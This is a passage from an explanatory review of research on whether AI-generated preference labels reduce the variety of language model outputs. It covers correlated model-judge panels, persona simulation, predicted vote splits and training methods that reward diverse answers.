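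Murthy and colleagues found that no model matched the variety of real people across the two tasks. Preference-tuned models were generally less varied than their counterparts without preference tuning, with some exceptions in the Gemma family. But four of the five preference-tuned models had learned from AI labels, and only one, Llama 2 Chat, from human labels. The researchers left out its counterpart, the untuned Llama 2, because it gave too many invalid answers, so there was no way to tell whether human labels had narrowed the outputs less than AI labels. They say it is unknown whether AI preferences make the loss of variety worse.

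Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2 DPO both descend from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and Tulu 2 DPO learned from AI labels. Shypula and colleagues studied both models but deliberately avoided such direct comparisons because the rest of the training differed. For example, Llama 2 Chat was trained with PPO and Tulu 2 DPO with DPO.

None of these studies measures variety while changing only the labeller. At least four other differences could pass for an effect of uniform labels.

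The first confounding factor is the strength of the labeller. A judge that notices more errors will train a model that makes fewer of them, which reduces the variety of its outputs. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 judge in the study by Lee and colleagues matched people's choices 78% of the time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time. Comparing a strong judge with careless annotators would therefore mix up the effects of accurate grading and consistent grading. Where a correct answer exists, measuring variety only among correct answers helps separate the two.

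The candidate answers may also come from different models, and a labeller can't choose a kind of answer that isn't among them. The source of the candidates sometimes has little effect on quality. Sharma and colleagues found that Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% when trained on pairs built from its own answers and 68.5% when trained on pairs built from Llama 7B's. They did not measure variety, which could be more sensitive to the range of candidates.

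Answer length can distort measurements of variety. Kirk and colleagues caution that most of these measures change with length, and that RLHF models tend to write more. If an AI judge favored long answers more than people did, a model trained on its feedback could score differently on variety because of length alone. Karouzos and colleagues report that length did not explain the ranking of the Olmo 3 models, but each new comparison still needs to be checked for this effect.

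Finally, developers may stop training the two models at different points. Lee and colleagues saved several versions of each model and picked four that scored highly with the reward model. They chose among these by asking a language model to compare each version's answers with the starting model's, and by reading about a dozen examples themselves. A model judge therefore helped to select even the model trained on human labels. If the judge tended to pick less varied versions, the two final models could be more alike in variety than their labels alone would have made them. Comparing versions that have diverged equally from the starting model would remove one source of error, since a model that has diverged further may be less varied regardless of who supplied its labels.

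## Whether several model judges can stand in for disagreeing people

Developers who find one model judge too uniform but cannot pay for human labels could try to restore the variety. They could add judges built on other models, have one model play many annotators, ask one judge to predict how people's votes would split, or keep the judge and reward the trained model for varied answers.

Artificial disagreement can replace disagreement among people only if it occurs on the same pairs of outputs and splits the labels in roughly the same proportions. Randomly flipping labels is an easy way to add disagreement, but the flips are as likely on questions of fact as on matters of taste.

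### Judges built on different models

Judges built on different models have different preferences. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers and four open models chose between two answers to a scientific question, both with citations. Their larger dataset has 12,249 pairs. They estimated how much an answer's chance of being chosen changed when its lead over the other answer on a given feature grew by one standard deviation.

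When an answer had more citations, its chance of being preferred fell by 3.5 percentage points with human judges, 2.1 with Llama and 12.8 with Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge. Citations had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, but Skywork and the human judges did not.

But all four models favoured answers that spread their citations over more sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for people. All four also had a much stronger preference than people for content that the other answer lacked. Pooling these judges would dilute their differences over length but not the preferences they share, just as adding annotators leaves typicality bias in place. The models may differ from people partly because only the people could open the cited papers.

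Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that models agreed with each other far more than people did. Two students from a group of 33 labelled each of 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, and kappa between students was about 0.4. Kappa between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was above 0.8 for the untuned versions and 0.75 for the tuned ones. However, the models' labels recorded which answer was easier for each model to predict, not which it chose when asked, so two models could agree on these labels and still give different verdicts as judges. The two OpenAI judges in Yagubyan's study, which did give verdicts, matched on only 76% of pairs.

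The models also disagreed about different pairs than the students did. Dsouza and Kovatchev found an overlap of less than 7% between the pairs that sharply divided two models and those that sharply divided the students. The students' own sharp disagreements when rating answers separately overlapped by only 25% with those when comparing answers, so the form of the question accounts for some of the mismatch.

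In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), by contrast, thirteen models sorted texts into categories using the instructions from earlier studies, and they disagreed much more on texts that human coders had also disagreed on. The study attributes much of the disagreement between models and people to ambiguity in the texts or instructions. Ambiguity can cause disagreement among models and among people even when their tastes don't differ, so the result may not extend to choosing between two good poems.

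A panel's size can therefore be a poor guide to how many separate opinions it contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that number with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges provide nine effective votes if their errors are unrelated, but only one if they always make the same errors.

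Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, compared with 5.8 for people. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine models missed the majority answer on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such case. In about half of these shared errors, the models answered that the sentences contradicted each other when most people did not.

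The panel also provided about two effective votes on a set of preference pairs, but those pairs test whether judges can recognise the better answer. Kohli's figures therefore measure whether judges depart together from a majority or correct answer, not whether they prefer the same one among several acceptable answers. But the figures show that models from different companies can lean the same way where people do not.

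Developers often combine a panel's verdicts by majority vote. In Kohli's main test, the vote matched the most common human answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the vote did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge.

Voting also discards the disagreement that developers wanted from the panel. If three of five judges always prefer rhyme and two always prefer free verse, a vote would choose rhyme for all hundred pairs of goldfish poems. A single judge that always prefers rhyme would give the same result with a fifth as many judgments. Picking one of the five judges at random for each pair would select about 40 free-verse poems.

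### Whether different models write alike

Models from different companies may share tastes because they learn from overlapping data. *Artificial Hivemind* measures how similar models' writing is. In its main comparison, 25 models answered each open-ended request 50 times. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 71% to 82%, where 100% means identical embeddings. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

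The study compared these similarities with those between answers to different requests, which are typically between 10% and 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this baseline was too weak. An answer about a new religion and one about oxygen in the air share neither topic nor vocabulary, so almost any two relevant answers to the same request would look alike by comparison.

They proposed a stricter baseline: the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original study's models and identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read the answers and sorted them. The median similarity between answers expressing different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70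 by the second, close to the bottom of the 71% to 82% range.

The original study treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and about 61% of its same-request pairs passed that threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 32% of different-idea pairs also passed it by the first method and 20% by the second. The original rate is two to three times as high, so some of the effect remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

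The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its random pairs are not a matched baseline. Neither study has a usable set of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of what people submitted. Without such answers, nobody can tell whether the models are more alike than a group of human writers would be. Many people might also compare time to a river, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors.

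Models that write similar answers don't necessarily judge answers similarly either. A model that nearly always compares time to a river might still prefer a comparison to a thief when judging the two. The similarity between models' answers matters more directly when developers use several models to write the candidate answers. *Artificial Hivemind* warns that developers may overestimate how much variety this adds.

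### One model playing many annotators

Using several models takes more work than running one model many times, perhaps with a different persona each time. But in AlpacaFarm, most of the variation between simulated annotators came from differences between the underlying models.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether a model's answers over repeated runs can match a given probability split. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A every time, and B every time when they reversed the probabilities. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of runs.

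Raising the sampling temperature cannot fix this. In some of the tests, the model's top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next. Restoring a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the intended split. For the open model OLMo-2, the average error was 24% before post-training, 32% after fine-tuning on example answers, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning.

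They then tried 100 personas on 100 questions from American opinion surveys, giving each persona a race, sex, age, education, income and political party. They repeated a subset 50 times, and 57% of the combinations of persona and question in it produced the same answer every time.

The personas did not divide as people did. To match the real survey results, 46% of their answers would have had to change. Copying the characteristics of the actual respondents did not help, as the error was then 48%. The repetition itself need not be a fault, because people with settled views would also keep giving the same answers and could still disagree with one another.

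Jang and colleagues reduced the error to 36% by randomly varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona's description. Varying only spacing, punctuation and an introductory phrase had almost no effect. The original answers were so uniform that almost any extra variation would have brought them closer to the survey, so the researchers checked whether the added variation followed real differences between people. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas became more like the real gap, and it was in the right direction on 76% of questions, up from 64%.

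Some of the added disagreement therefore matched people's, but more than a third of the answers were still in the wrong place. The technique could work less well for judging preference pairs, because a judge biased towards the first answer could change its choice when the order changes, and so look divided on pairs that people find easy.

### Asking one judge how people would vote

A model that cannot sample from a distribution may still be able to describe it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each option, the error on the survey questions was 22%, less than half the error with personas. Even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, the error was 34%, compared with 49% for personas.

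On preference pairs and similar material, asking a model to estimate what share of annotators would choose a label works better than sampling its answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tests both methods on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the HelpSteer2 preferences. For sampling, each model named the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers used the split among those answers.

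Direct estimates came closer than sampling to the human split in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98% on items where at least a third of the annotators had disagreed with the majority. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority's label, so here too, agreement with the majority is a poor guide to how well a method matches the split.

On the contested items, reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers came closer to the human split than comparable models without that training in only 18% of comparisons. They did better on the random sample. The researchers suggest that training on problems with a single correct answer may prepare models poorly for questions with several defensible ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help either. For HelpSteer2, five examples made the estimated splits less accurate in every comparison.

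These win rates show which method was more accurate, but not whether either was accurate enough to replace human votes. On each contested item, the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators. A model that answered "50%" for every item, regardless of content, would have been wrong by at most 17 percentage points.

The predicted split also depends on which model makes the prediction. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open models estimate how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. When a model repeated the task, its top choices soon stopped changing, but different sizes of Llama gave very different distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and higher the more they differ, was between 0.36 and 0.50 for different sizes of Llama. It was between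 0.13 and 0.33 when the researchers changed details of the prompt, such as who was travelling.

Huang and colleagues had no human choices to compare with these predictions, so they could not tell which model was most accurate. A developer would face the same problem with a new set of preference pairs. One model's guess that people would split 60 to 40 may look like a record of their preferences if the model gives it consistently.

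Checking the guess requires some human votes, though perhaps on only a sample of pairs. The check also has to cover more than averages. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), which compares preferences between pieces of code, points out that a consistent bias can match human medians by accident.

Even with accurate predictions, developers would need a method such as Soft Preference Learning to preserve the predicted split in training.

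### Rewarding variety with one judge

Developers can also keep a single judge and change how training uses its scores. *Diverse Preference Optimization* changes which answers make up a preference pair. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. The method then takes the rarest high-scoring answer as the chosen one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one. Training continues with the usual DPO formula.

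A threshold determines which scores count as high or low. If the scores run from 2 to 10 and the threshold is 25%, answers above 8 are high and answers below 4 are low. A threshold of 0% gives the ordinary pairing of the best answer with the worst, and a threshold of 50% puts every answer in one group or the other. Developers can measure rarity by how improbable an answer is under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by asking another model.

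In one test, *Diverse Preference Optimization* had Llama 3.1 8B invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, the number of different values, averaged over the three details, was 24% of the number of valid outputs. Ordinary DPO on newly generated answers reduced this to 9%, while the paper's method raised it to 54%, with similar quality scores. The task was unusually favourable to this method, because every correctly formatted description counted as equally good.

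A second test asked for five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With a threshold of 30%, the method produced 75% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. The new method's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score. When the researchers turned such lists into full stories, a higher threshold gave more variety and lower quality. At 50%, the stories scored below those of the original model.

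Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built variety into the reward itself. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which of them amount to the same answer. The researchers trained the classifier on people's judgements of whether two answers were equivalent. Each answer then receives

reward = quality score × share of the other answers that differ from it

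In their example, two of four jokes about programming use the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep their full scores.

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers per prompt on a test of variety. Training on quality alone reduced this to 2.08, while training on the joint reward raised it slightly, to 5.49. The method from *Diverse Preference Optimization* averaged 4.34 in the same comparison. The joint reward also produced better answers according to GPT-4o, with a win rate of 55%, compared with 49% for quality alone.

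When asked where to look first for a leather wallet, the larger Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with the joint reward, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with a different reason for Bellroy each time.

Li and colleagues used the same reward model to score quality in both of their conditions. Using one consistent scorer therefore does not necessarily make a model's outputs less varied, because the effect depends on what else training rewards.

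Counting distinct answers matters here because the embeddings of answers can become more varied without the answers containing more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors to encourage originality, the answers' embeddings became much more varied. But under the two strongest rewordings, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that increase could have been due to chance.

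Neither method makes the model's variety match people's. Under the joint reward, the judge's scores determine the proportion of each kind of answer, whatever share of people prefer it. Suppose a judge gives rhyming poems a score of 0.9 and free verse 0.6. In a large group of answers, and ignoring the drift penalty, the two forms earn equal rewards when 60% of the poems rhyme, because each score is multiplied by the share of poems in the other form, and 0.9 × 0.4 equals 0.6 × 0.6. If the judge gives free verse only 0.1, the balance moves to 90% rhyme.

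*Diverse Preference Optimization* can even make a model write less of what a minority of readers prefers. Suppose the minority prefers free verse, but the judge gives high scores to all the rhyming poems and low scores to all the free verse. The method then pairs the rarest rhyming poem with the most common free-verse one, and training makes the rhyming poems more varied while pushing the model away from free verse.
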